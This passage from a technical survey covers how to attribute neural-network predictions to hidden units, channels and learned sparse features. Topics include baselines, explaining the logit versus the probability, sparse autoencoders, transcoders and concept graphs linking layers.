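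Lundstrom and colleagues point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels zero attribution, because they are the same in the image and the baseline. This happens even when the picture is of a blackbird and its black feathers identify it. The problem affects hidden units less, because a unit that responds to a dark shape against a bright background will still change as the background brightens. But a unit that responds to plain black areas may already be fully active on the baseline, in which case its contribution would be close to zero however much the network relies on it.

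Lundstrom and colleagues list the main remedies. One is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Another is to average over many training images used as baselines, on the argument that solid black and white images are unlike anything in the training data. A third replaces the dimming with a path that starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Each remedy changes what the picture is compared with. With training images as baselines, for example, the contributions explain why this picture's score is higher or lower than average, and a unit that is equally active on nearly every picture contributes little.

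Ablation and Shapley values also require defining what it means for a unit to be absent while others are present. The calculations above set absent units to their baseline activations. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that averages the output over all inputs consistent with the units that are present. This avoids impossible combinations, such as $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 1$ in the example, where the two are always equal.

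The alternative gives strange results when units are closely related, as units in the same layer often are. Suppose $x$ is equally often 0 and 1, so that the average output is 0.25. Any one of the three activations is enough to determine $x$, and therefore the output, so the three units are interchangeable and the Shapley formula divides the remaining 0.25 equally among them. The pointed-ear detector gets a positive share, although it only ever lowers the output, because the calculation measures how much each unit reveals about the input rather than how the unit affects the prediction.

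## Does it matter whether the probability or the logit is explained?

The output $F$ in the formulas above can be any single number the network computes. For a classifier, the obvious choices are a category's logit and its probability, and researchers often write about one while calculating the other. Melander and colleagues speak of a channel's net effect on "the prediction", but by default they attribute the top logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that explain why a language model gives a word a high probability, but those methods trace the word's logit.

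Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, trace part of the confusion to software. Classifiers written in the widely used PyTorch library usually output logits rather than probabilities. Attribution tools such as Captum therefore often explain the logit, even when they use a method like integrated gradients that was meant for the probability.

### How the softmax changes a contribution

For logits $z_k$, the softmax is $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative is

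$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c\,(1[c = k] - p_k)$$

where $1[c = k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the category $c$ itself and 0 if it is a rival. So $p_c$ rises with the category's own logit at the rate $p_c(1 - p_c)$ and falls with a rival's logit at the rate $p_c p_k$. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability with respect to a hidden unit is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_j} = p_c \sum_k p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_j} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_j}\right)$$

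A unit therefore affects a category's probability only if it changes that category's logit and those of the other categories differently, with the most probable alternatives mattering most. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same relation for heat maps.

Suppose a network with three categories gives a picture logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for car, so that $p(\text{cat}) = 0.721$. One hidden unit, which perhaps detects fur, adds 1 to both the cat and dog logits. Removing it lowers the cat logit by 1 but lowers $p(\text{cat})$ only to 0.705, because the dog logit falls too. If the unit had also added 1 to the car logit, removing it wouldn't have changed any probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

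Another unit lowers the dog logit by 2 and doesn't affect the cat logit. Removing it raises the dog logit to 5 while the cat logit stays at 4, which cuts $p(\text{cat})$ to 0.268. An attribution of the cat logit would give this unit zero contribution, even though the network would predict "dog" without it.

The derivative $p_c(1 - p_c)$ also approaches zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, so gradients of the probability vanish when the network is confident. This is another case of saturation, here at the output. In one of Cai's examples, a small ResNet gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The heat map for the logit highlighted the animal, but the one for the probability did not.

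In exact arithmetic, confidence wouldn't affect the ranking of the units, because it shrinks all their slopes by the same factor, so rounding probably caused the failure on the axolotl. Dividing the slopes by $p_c(1 - p_c)$ gives the slopes of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$, which still compare the category with its rivals but don't vanish.

### Five possible targets

The table shows how removing each unit changes five possible targets. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many categories.

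| Target | Intact network | Without the fur unit | Without the dog-suppressing unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | 3 | 4 | What raised the raw score for "cat"? |
| Probability of cat | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.268 | What made "cat" likely among all the categories? |
| Log-probability of cat | −0.327 | −0.349 | −1.318 | What lowered the training loss, if "cat" is correct? |
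| Cat logit minus dog logit | 1 | 1 | −1 | Why "cat" rather than "dog"? |
| Entropy | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.610 | What made the network more or less certain? |

Removing the dog-suppressing unit switches the answer from "cat" to "dog" but hardly changes the entropy. The network now gives "dog" about as much probability as it gave "cat" before. Entropy is therefore a poor target for explaining why the network predicted a particular category.

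The usual training loss is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct category. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this to argue for explaining the probability rather than the logit. The slope of that probability is enough to calculate a unit's effect on the loss, whereas calculating it from logits requires the slope of every category's logit.

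They also tried the log-probability, and most of their heat maps differed little from those for the probability. The formulas imply this for methods that use slopes at a single input, because the two sets of slopes differ only by the factor $p_c$. Methods that average slopes along a path can give different results because $p_c$ changes along the path. They tried one such method, and its results did differ.

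Only the logit and the difference between two logits are additive in the last layer. Channel $k$ contributes $(w_k^{\text{cat}} - w_k^{\text{dog}})F_k$ to the difference, and these contributions add up exactly, apart from a constant. Effects on the probability don't add up in this way. Removing the fur unit lowers $p(\text{cat})$ by 0.016 and removing the dog-suppressing unit lowers it by 0.454, but removing both lowers it by 0.456 rather than 0.470. Effects on log-probability and entropy aren't additive either. Conductance and Shapley values are still complete for these targets, but each unit's share depends on the other units' activations, even in the last layer.

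Another advantage of the difference between two logits is that we can compute it from the probabilities, as $\log(p_{\text{cat}}/p_{\text{dog}})$. We can't recover a single logit this way, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas exploited this in VGG19, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations of all the channels at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every logit. The altered network gave the same probabilities as the original for every picture. They made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by the average slope of the chosen output with respect to that channel's units. In their examples, the heat maps for the probability stayed the same, but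 those for the logit moved to the top-left corner, away from the soccer ball or dog they were supposed to locate.

Lerma and Lucas made this change on purpose, and say only that training could conceivably produce something like it. Still, two networks that always give the same outputs can have different logit attributions. This is a particular problem for integrated gradients, which is supposed to give such networks the same attributions. Lerma and Lucas recommend explaining the probability for path methods such as integrated gradients, which are less prone to vanishing gradients because they also use gradients from inputs where the network is unsure. They think the logit may work better for Grad-CAM.

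### Subtracting the evidence for other categories

Starting from a single logit can also produce nearly the same explanation for every category. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found this with layer-wise relevance propagation. In pictures containing both a zebra and an elephant, the heat maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs and pooling steps, which send relevance back to the same units whichever category is being explained. Their propagation rule may also be partly responsible, because in all but the first layer it uses only positive weights and so can't capture evidence against a category.

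Their remedy, contrastive relevance propagation, repeats the calculation for an artificial "non-zebra" category with the same total score. It then subtracts the non-zebra map from the zebra map and keeps the positive values. One version builds "non-zebra" by sharing the score equally among all the other categories, and another reverses the signs of the zebra weights in the last layer. Both versions separated the zebra from the elephant.

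To test the maps on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch at each map's peak and measured the average fall in the correct category's output:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other categories | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
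| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrast helped a good deal on AlexNet, the older network, but only slightly on VGG16. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps barely depend on the category, did best on VGG16. This suggests that the test mostly rewards finding the main object rather than telling categories apart. Gu and colleagues concede that their contrastive maps remain similar for similar categories.

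In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) start the relevance from the softmax derivative instead. In the three-category example, "cat" would start with a relevance of 0.201, "dog" with −0.191 and "car" with −0.010. Likely rival categories therefore count for more than unlikely ones, as they do in the probability itself. But these starting values always sum to zero, so the method can't divide the probability of 0.721 into shares.

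### Does the choice improve the explanation?

Wang and Wang weight the rivals in the same way, by how likely each one is, and subtract their average attribution from the category's own. They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to explaining the probability directly. An unweighted average worked badly on a set of 200 bird species. It produced maps that looked almost the same as the ordinary ones, because all 199 rivals counted equally and most were irrelevant.

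They tested the weighted version on pictures of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using only pictures for which the network gave its second-ranked category a probability above 0.1. In each picture, they kept either the regions that a heat map marked as positive for a category or the regions it marked as negative, and blurred the rest. They then measured how the network divided its probability between its top two categories.

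For birds, the second choice started with an average share of 0.290. With Grad-CAM maps of its logit, keeping the positive regions raised the share to 0.406, but keeping the negative regions also raised it, to 0.418. With maps of its probability, keeping the positive regions raised the share to 0.776, and keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.137. The logit maps therefore did not separate evidence for the second choice from evidence against it.

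In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the bird experiment with their own code and found much the same pattern. But they couldn't reproduce the look of the original heat maps, and they had to correct an equation and a parameter value in another experiment.

The test somewhat favours probability explanations, because it scores each map by a change in relative probability. Wang and Wang conclude that logit explanations are better at locating objects, that probability explanations are better at showing the contrast between categories, and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

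Cai's comparison on the full ImageNet validation set slightly favoured the logit. When ResNet-18 was given only the parts of a picture that a Grad-CAM map emphasised, the probability of its original answer fell by an average of 30.2 per cent with logit maps and 32.6 per cent with probability maps (a smaller fall is better). The logit did better on five of Cai's six measures, all by modest margins. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bird result, since Wang and Wang chose pictures with a strong rival class, where the contrast between classes should matter most.

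Cai also proposes a combined target, the logit plus the log-probability, which reduced the average fall to 18.7 per cent and did best on four of the six measures. But its maps were broader, with an average intensity of 38.7 per cent against 27.6 for the logit. A broader map leaves more of the picture visible, which could by itself make the fall smaller. Cai acknowledges that a useless map giving nearly every pixel the same weight can score almost perfectly on several of these measures. The combined target also brings back the logit's sensitivity to evidence shared by all categories.

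All these experiments compared heat maps. Palit and colleagues studied hidden features, but in language models and with targets that differ more than a logit and a probability do. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, they traced the features behind the logit of the next word and those behind a toxicity score computed from the model's internal activations. Removing the features found only for the toxicity score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 on average and never changed the next word. Removing those found only for the logit changed the word every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for a truthfulness score, but the choice of target clearly affected which features they found.

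### When people choose between two options

An experiment that asks people whether a picture shows a cat or a dog poses a question of the form "Why P, rather than Q?", as *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) puts it. The participants can't answer "car", so how much the picture looks like a car shouldn't affect their choice, but it does affect the network's probability for "cat".

Suppose a hidden unit in the three-category network lowers the car logit by 5. Removing it raises the car logit from 0 to 5, and $p(\text{cat})$ falls from 0.721 to 0.245. An attribution of the probability would rank this unit as important. But the probability of "dog" falls in the same proportion, so a network restricted to the two options would prefer "cat" exactly as strongly as before. Its probability for "cat" would be

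$$\frac{p_{\text{cat}}}{p_{\text{cat}} + p_{\text{dog}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}})}}$$

which is 0.731 with or without the unit. This depends only on the difference between the two logits, so that difference is the appropriate target, and it has the advantage of being additive. The fur unit contributes nothing to it, which makes sense because fur doesn't help anyone decide between a cat and a dog. An attribution of the cat logit would count fur as important, and the network would then seem to disagree with people who had ignored it for good reason.

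The options in an experiment are often broader than the network's categories. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, for example, so the researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the breeds before comparing "dog" with "cat". The target becomes

$$\log \sum_{k \in \text{cats}} e^{z_k} - \log \sum_{k \in \text{dogs}} e^{z_k}$$

With more than two options, the same approach works if the researcher applies the softmax only to the options that people were offered. The logits for cars and other excluded categories still don't affect the target, but the target is no longer exactly additive, because the influence of each breed's logit depends on that breed's predicted probability for the picture.

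## Should the features be single units or learned combinations?

The methods described so far divide a prediction among units or channels. The result is easy to interpret if each channel responds to one kind of thing, but some respond to several. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a channel in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they generated to activate it strongly showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a feature that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic.

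Suppose this channel contributes 2 to the logit for "tabby cat" on a picture of a cat sitting on a car. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show whether the channel was responding to the cat, the car or both. Connections between units are even harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

### Why a unit can have several meanings

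One layer of InceptionV1 has a channel that detects cars by their windows and wheels. In the next layer, several channels that mainly detect dogs also respond to cars, and no channel is a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units for other purposes. Later layers can recover which one is present as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

A feature can correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across a layer. A layer of 2,048 channels has at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly, and the total interference stays small if few features are present at once, so a layer can represent more features than it has channels.

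Units can also become polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues point out that this happens if a network has enough room for its features but their directions don't line up with its units. Polysemantic units even appear in small models with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause matters in a trained network.

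*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that a polysemantic unit isn't enough to demonstrate superposition, because that requires finding more features than units. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports neurons in a vision-language model that respond to several distinct visual features, and treats them as evidence of superposition. By the 2023 paper's standard, these responses show only that the neurons are polysemantic.

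Polysemantic units and units with one clear meaning occur in the same layer. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the polysemantic ones become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1.

A unit can also seem to have one meaning when it doesn't. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined a unit in AlexNet and found that 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But the other 1,182 monarchs in their set activated it less strongly, and 72 of them didn't activate it at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, over 99 per cent of the pictures above it showed something else, partly because fewer than one picture in 500 was a monarch. Someone who named this unit from its top pictures would misread its contribution on most others.

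### Dividing a prediction among directions

A small example shows the benefit of using directions as features. Suppose the last layer has two channels. A dog adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second, while a car adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. A picture of a dog beside a car gives activations of (3, 3). If the weights for "beagle" are 1 and −0.5, the channels contribute +3 and −1.5, so the logit is 1.5. Each channel's contribution mixes the effects of the dog and the car.

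We can divide the same logit by feature instead. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its strength in this picture, and $e$ whatever part of the activations $h$ the features fail to reconstruct. Then

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + e, \qquad S_c = \sum_i f_i\,(w^c \cdot d_i) + w^c \cdot e$$

where $w^c$ is the list of weights for category $c$. The dog contributes $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and the car contributes $1 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. This division shows that the car had no effect, which the channel contributions hid.

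Using learned features introduces the last term, the error. Suppose a method estimates the dog's strength as 0.8 instead of 1. The features then account for only 1.2 of the logit, and the error accounts for the other 0.3. If the method had instead underestimated the car's strength by 0.2, the error in the activations would have been just as large, but it would not have affected the logit.

The usual measure of reconstruction, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in the activations that the features reproduce. As the example shows, $R^2$ doesn't determine how much of the prediction the features miss. A researcher can measure that by treating the reconstruction error as one more feature and calculating its contribution. In earlier layers, this requires one of the methods for hidden units.

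### Channels, clusters and named directions

Whole channels are the simplest alternative to single units. Adding up the contributions within each channel introduces no error, but it loses information about where they came from and doesn't separate the different concepts that a polysemantic channel responds to.

Clusters group channels that tend to act together. If every channel belongs to exactly one cluster, the contributions still add up to the same total. But the cat-and-car channel has to go entirely into one cluster, so a "cat" cluster that contains it would include some evidence from cars.

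Directions can split a channel between features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, reconstructs a layer exactly if we keep all the components. But it never finds more directions than there are units, so it can't separate features in superposition. Another approach is to choose a property in advance and subtract the layer's overall average activation from its average on inputs with that property. The resulting direction has a known meaning, but this approach covers only properties that somebody thought of. Shi and colleagues also stress that a property can be readable from a layer without the network using it.

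### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, and it can learn more of them than the layer has units. In Shi and colleagues' notation, it computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

The first step turns the activations $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, using a function $\sigma$ such as a ReLU. The second adds the directions in the columns of $D$, each multiplied by its strength, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while keeping most strengths at zero. This assumes that any one input contains only a few of the features the network has learned, so a description with few active features is more likely to match them.

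The method needs no labels, but it introduces several kinds of error. The original version penalised large strengths, which made the autoencoder underestimate them, as in the dog example. Later versions fix this, for example by keeping only a set number of the strongest features.

Another problem is that training a sparse autoencoder rewards reproducing whatever varies most, whether or not it affects the output. In one language-model experiment that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary sparse autoencoder assigned 593 features to a group around a single high-variance direction, even though disrupting that direction barely changed the output. An autoencoder that was also trained to preserve the output assigned two features to that group.

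An autoencoder can reconstruct data well with the wrong features. In a test with artificial data, researchers mixed 3,200 known directions into 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features. Two designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned features. A third design recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions. Researchers can't run this check on a real network because they don't know its true directions.

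The error can greatly affect the network's behaviour. In a small language model, researchers traced grammatical behaviour to about 100 interpretable sparse features, but the model broke down when they removed its main layers' reconstruction errors, which they couldn't interpret.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer, whereas a transcoder imitates a block of the network. The transcoder turns the block's input into sparse features and uses them to predict the block's output. This makes it much simpler to calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer, because the calculation no longer has to pass through the original block's nonlinearity.

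The resulting explanation describes the transcoder, and it applies to the network only as far as the imitation is accurate. A common remedy is to add the part of each output that the transcoder misses back in as an error term, so that the combined model gives exactly the network's answer for that input. The error term guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder has captured the computation.

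Studies also disagree about how transcoders compare with sparse autoencoders. One found that transcoders did as well or better on three language models, while another found that they did worse in all six layers it tested. Each group may have tuned its favoured method more carefully.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on channels' contributions to the output instead of on their activations. They call this method contribution decomposition, or CODEC.

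The data are the channel contributions mentioned earlier, calculated for ResNet-50 on 50,000 pictures by applying integrated gradients to the top logit in ten steps. For each layer, these form a table with one row per channel and one column per picture. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each column from a few "modes". A mode is a list of non-negative weights, one per channel, so it represents channels that act together. The standard version has three times as many modes as the layer has channels.

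The contributions differed from activations even before this decomposition. Melander and colleagues measured how concentrated they were with the Hoyer index, which for a list $c$ of $d$ channel values is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \sum_k |c_k| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2}}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The sparsity index is 0 if all channels have values of equal size and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero value. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer and became sparser with depth, so a typical prediction depends on fewer channels than are active.

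The positive and negative effects within a channel also became less correlated in deeper layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both kinds of effect to remove redundancy between similar parts of a picture, as some cells in the retina do, but they haven't tested this explanation.

The autoencoder reconstructed the contributions with an average $R^2$ of 0.85, against 0.84 for one trained on activations, so contributions weren't noticeably easier to compress. But the modes learned from contributions correlated better with ImageNet categories than those learned from activations, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder was trained without labels. Part of that advantage arises because a contribution depends on the slope of the top category's logit, and so carries information about which category the network chose.

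The main analysis of modes uses only positive contributions, so the modes show which channels raised the top logit together but not which ones lowered it. They also leave out channels that only suppress a rival category, like the dog-suppressing unit in the earlier example. But Melander and colleagues also calculated contributions to the difference between the top two categories, and could decompose these with an $R^2$ above 0.85 in the four layers they analysed.

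The ablation tests are better evidence than the correlations. For each category, Melander and colleagues took the mode that correlated with it best and either removed the channels with the largest weights or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen using the two best modes, greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows but left other categories largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify black widows and nothing else. Across randomly sampled categories, contribution modes required fewer channels than activation modes to produce such effects. Removing the channels of all the dog-related modes in a late layer stopped the network from recognising dogs but had little effect on other categories.

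These results support using contributions rather than activations to choose channels. They are less informative about whether the autoencoder is necessary, because the main comparison omits the simpler method of ranking channels by their average contribution to "black widow". The tests also remove whole channels, so they can't show that a mode has separated the meanings of a polysemantic channel.

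Melander and colleagues report that the modes hardly changed when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, but for this comparison they summed all the modes related to a category. Different settings produced different numbers of modes for "black widow" with very similar sums. The summed pattern for a category therefore seems stable, but it's less clear that the individual modes are.

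Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, treating each number in a token as a channel and summing its contributions over all tokens. They explained the softmax probability instead of the logit used for ResNet-50, so the comparison isn't exact. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and ablations based on them were again more specific to the chosen category. But the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, perhaps because summing over tokens doesn't suit a network that treats positions differently.

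The transformer results also show that correlation with a category is a poor guide to importance. Activation modes correlated with categories better than contribution modes did, but in the deeper half of the network, removing an activation mode's main token features harmed other categories more than the category the mode was supposed to represent.

Results for parts inside a block were weaker still. Removing the whole attention layer or the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, reduced performance by only about 10 per cent, because a shortcut carries information around them. As in ResNet-50, contributions inside a block are also incomplete because of the shortcut.

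### Replacing parts of a vision transformer

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested how well sparse features can replace the MLPs of a vision transformer. They used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing its representation with those of written category names.

An ordinary transcoder predicts an MLP's output from features in the same layer. A cross-layer transcoder also uses features from all the earlier layers:

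$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted output in layer $j$, $z_i$ holds the sparse features of layer $i$, and $W^{i \to j}$ converts those features into a contribution to layer $j$. The table gives results for a version that keeps at most 128 features active per token in each layer. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures classified correctly, first for the original model and then with the MLPs replaced in all 12 layers. The class token is the extra token from which CLIP takes its final representation.

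| Pictures and patch size | Average $R^2$ | Original | Class token replaced | All tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 pixels | 0.910 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 pixels | 0.937 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 58.82 |
| COCO, 32 pixels | 0.912 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 39.12 |
| COCO, 16 pixels | 0.938 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 42.08 |
| ImageNet-100, 32 pixels | 0.900 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 68.90 |
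| ImageNet-100, 16 pixels | 0.945 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 80.94 |

With 32-pixel patches, replacing all the layers lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on two of the three sets of pictures, even though the $R^2$ was about 0.9. Errors build up because each replaced layer passes its own on to the next. Replacing only the last two layers had almost no effect on accuracy.

The class-token results look much better, but they come from an easier test, because the original MLPs still process every patch and attention can still bring the results to the class token. Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the changes. On CIFAR-100 with 32-pixel patches, replacing the class token's MLPs in every layer changed the predicted category for 10.4 per cent of pictures, but accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points because about as many predictions became right as became wrong. When Chatzoudis and colleagues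 replaced the MLPs for the patches instead, 35.2 per cent of predictions changed.

A cross-layer transcoder is appealing because it divides each output among earlier layers. For patches, most of the credit went to the layer's own features, while for the class token it was spread over many layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this division by removing terms from the prediction of the last MLP's output. On ImageNet-100 with 32-pixel patches, removing the layer with the most credit lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 per cent, and keeping only the four layers with the most credit preserved accuracy. The effects on CIFAR-100 and COCO were much smaller, and they did not compare the results with removing a random layer.

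These tests show which terms matter within the transcoder, but the original network may work differently. Ordinary transcoders replaced the MLPs about equally well, and by design they assign all the credit to a layer's own features, so successful replacement doesn't show which division of credit is right. Chatzoudis and colleagues also assigned credit to whole layers rather than individual features, and their transcoders leave out attention.

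### The case for keeping single units

Single units and channels are parts of the network, so researchers can calculate their contributions without training a second model, choosing a number of features or accounting for reconstruction error. Ablating a channel changes the network itself, so the result doesn't depend on how well a second model approximates it. Two research groups studying the same network will also have the same list of channels, but they could easily learn different sparse features.

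The case for using single units depends on how many of them have a clear meaning, and the evidence is mixed. After thousands of hours studying individual units, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical one is understandable. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers images generated to activate units in AlexNet and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Fewer than 5 per cent of units in the two hidden layers they tested got a yes from at least 80 per cent of the volunteers. But the test was narrow because volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, which means that even a unit that clearly detected curves would have failed.

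Better tools may help interpret units. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) connected ResNet-50's pooled last-layer channels to an image generator. They could then vary one channel between its lowest and highest observed values and measure changes in parts of the generated animal, such as the size of its eyes. Errors in the generator could affect the interpretation of a channel, but not the channel's contribution to the prediction.

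For a convolutional network, it therefore makes sense to start with channels and use learned features where an important channel turns out to have several meanings. The argument for starting with single units is weaker for the numbers in a transformer's tokens. In ResNet-50, a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. The token states that pass between transformer blocks don't come directly from such a function, so there is less reason to expect each number to have its own meaning.

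## How are contributions followed from layer to layer?

A contribution method gives each layer its own list of important features, but the lists together don't show which earlier features feed which later ones. Suppose two early channels, $s_1$ and $s_2$, feed two later channels, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the logit is $t_1 + t_2$. In one network, $t_1 = s_1$ and $t_2 = s_2$. In another, $t_1 = s_2$ and $t_2 = s_1$. If every activation is 1 and the baseline is 0, all four channels contribute 1 to the logit in both networks. But if $s_1$ detects fur and $t_1$ detects ears, the ear detector depends on the fur detector in the first network and not in the second.

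To find a pathway, a researcher also needs a number for how much the earlier feature in each pair contributed to the later one. Researchers calculate this number in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

### Passing relevance through one channel

Layer-wise relevance propagation adds up the shares of relevance that a unit receives from the units above it. Concept relevance propagation, the method behind the bee-eater example, keeps some of these shares separate. Achtibat and colleagues start from a category's logit and pass relevance down to the layer that contains the channel of interest. They set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero and continue downwards, so any relevance that reaches the lower layers must have come through the chosen channel.

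The link from a channel $i$ in the layer below to the chosen channel $j$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u}\sum_{p} \frac{z_{ui,\,pj}}{z_{pj}}\, R_{pj}$$

where $R_{pj}$ is the relevance of channel $j$ at position $p$, $z_{pj}$ is the total input to that unit, and $z_{ui,\,pj}$ is the part of the input that comes from channel $i$ at position $u$. Suppose the "animal on branch" channel has a relevance of 2 at a single position, where its total input is 4. If a feather channel supplied 3 of this and a wood channel supplied 1, the feather link is 1.5 and the wood link is 0.5. Because the links add up to the channel's relevance, each one can be read as a percentage of it.

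The fractions in the formula depend only on the channel's inputs. The choice of category affects the result through $R_{pj}$, which can be negative. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, that responded to buttons or keys. When they explained the category "remote control" for a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, these signs were nearly reversed. The links beneath such channels also change sign, so a pathway depends on the category as well as the picture.

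The method takes little compute, about one backward pass for each channel followed. But it has the weaknesses of whichever relevance rule it uses, including saturation under the simplest rule.

### Links between groups of activations

Channels can mix several meanings, so other methods link clusters of similar activations. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds a graph for a whole category from 50 pictures. It divides each picture into segments using the activations of the layer under study, then clusters the segments from all the pictures. The centre of each cluster serves as a concept.

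To link an earlier concept to a later one, they first find the direction in the earlier layer that best separates the earlier concept's segments from random pictures. For each segment of the later concept, they then ask whether a slight move in that direction would bring the later activations closer to the later concept's centre. The edge weight is the fraction of segments for which it would. (As printed, their formula has the opposite sign, but their description makes the intention clear.)

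An edge weight of 0.9 therefore means that the earlier concept has a positive effect on the later one in 90 per cent of segments. The weight doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny positive effect in every segment gives an edge of 1, while a large one in half of them gives 0.5. An edge near 0 means that the effect is almost always negative, not that the concepts are unlinked.

To check the edges, Kowal and colleagues averaged them along all the routes from a concept to the category and compared this average with the category's logit when the network was given only that concept's segments. They found a positive correlation in every architecture they tested. The check is fairly loose because they summed the logits over a concept's segments, and the sum also depends on the number of segments.

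Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, measure the size of each influence, and do so for a single picture. In their Interlayer Concept Graph, a concept is the centre of a cluster of activation vectors, each of which holds all the channels at one position. They calculate an edge in four steps:

1. Rewrite the earlier layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts.
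2. Run these approximate activations through the part of the network between the two layers.
3. Score how well the resulting activations align with the later concept.
4. Use an attribution method to divide that score among the earlier concepts.

With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the edge from concept $q$ to concept $t$ is

$$\sum_p u_{pq} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_t(\alpha \hat{X})}{\partial u_{pq}}\, d\alpha$$

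where $u_{pq}$ is the strength of concept $q$ at position $p$, $\hat{X}$ is the approximate activations, and $S_t$ is the alignment score for concept $t$. These edges measure alignment rather than shares of a logit, so multiplying them along a route doesn't give the route's contribution to the prediction.

### Testing the links by insertion and deletion

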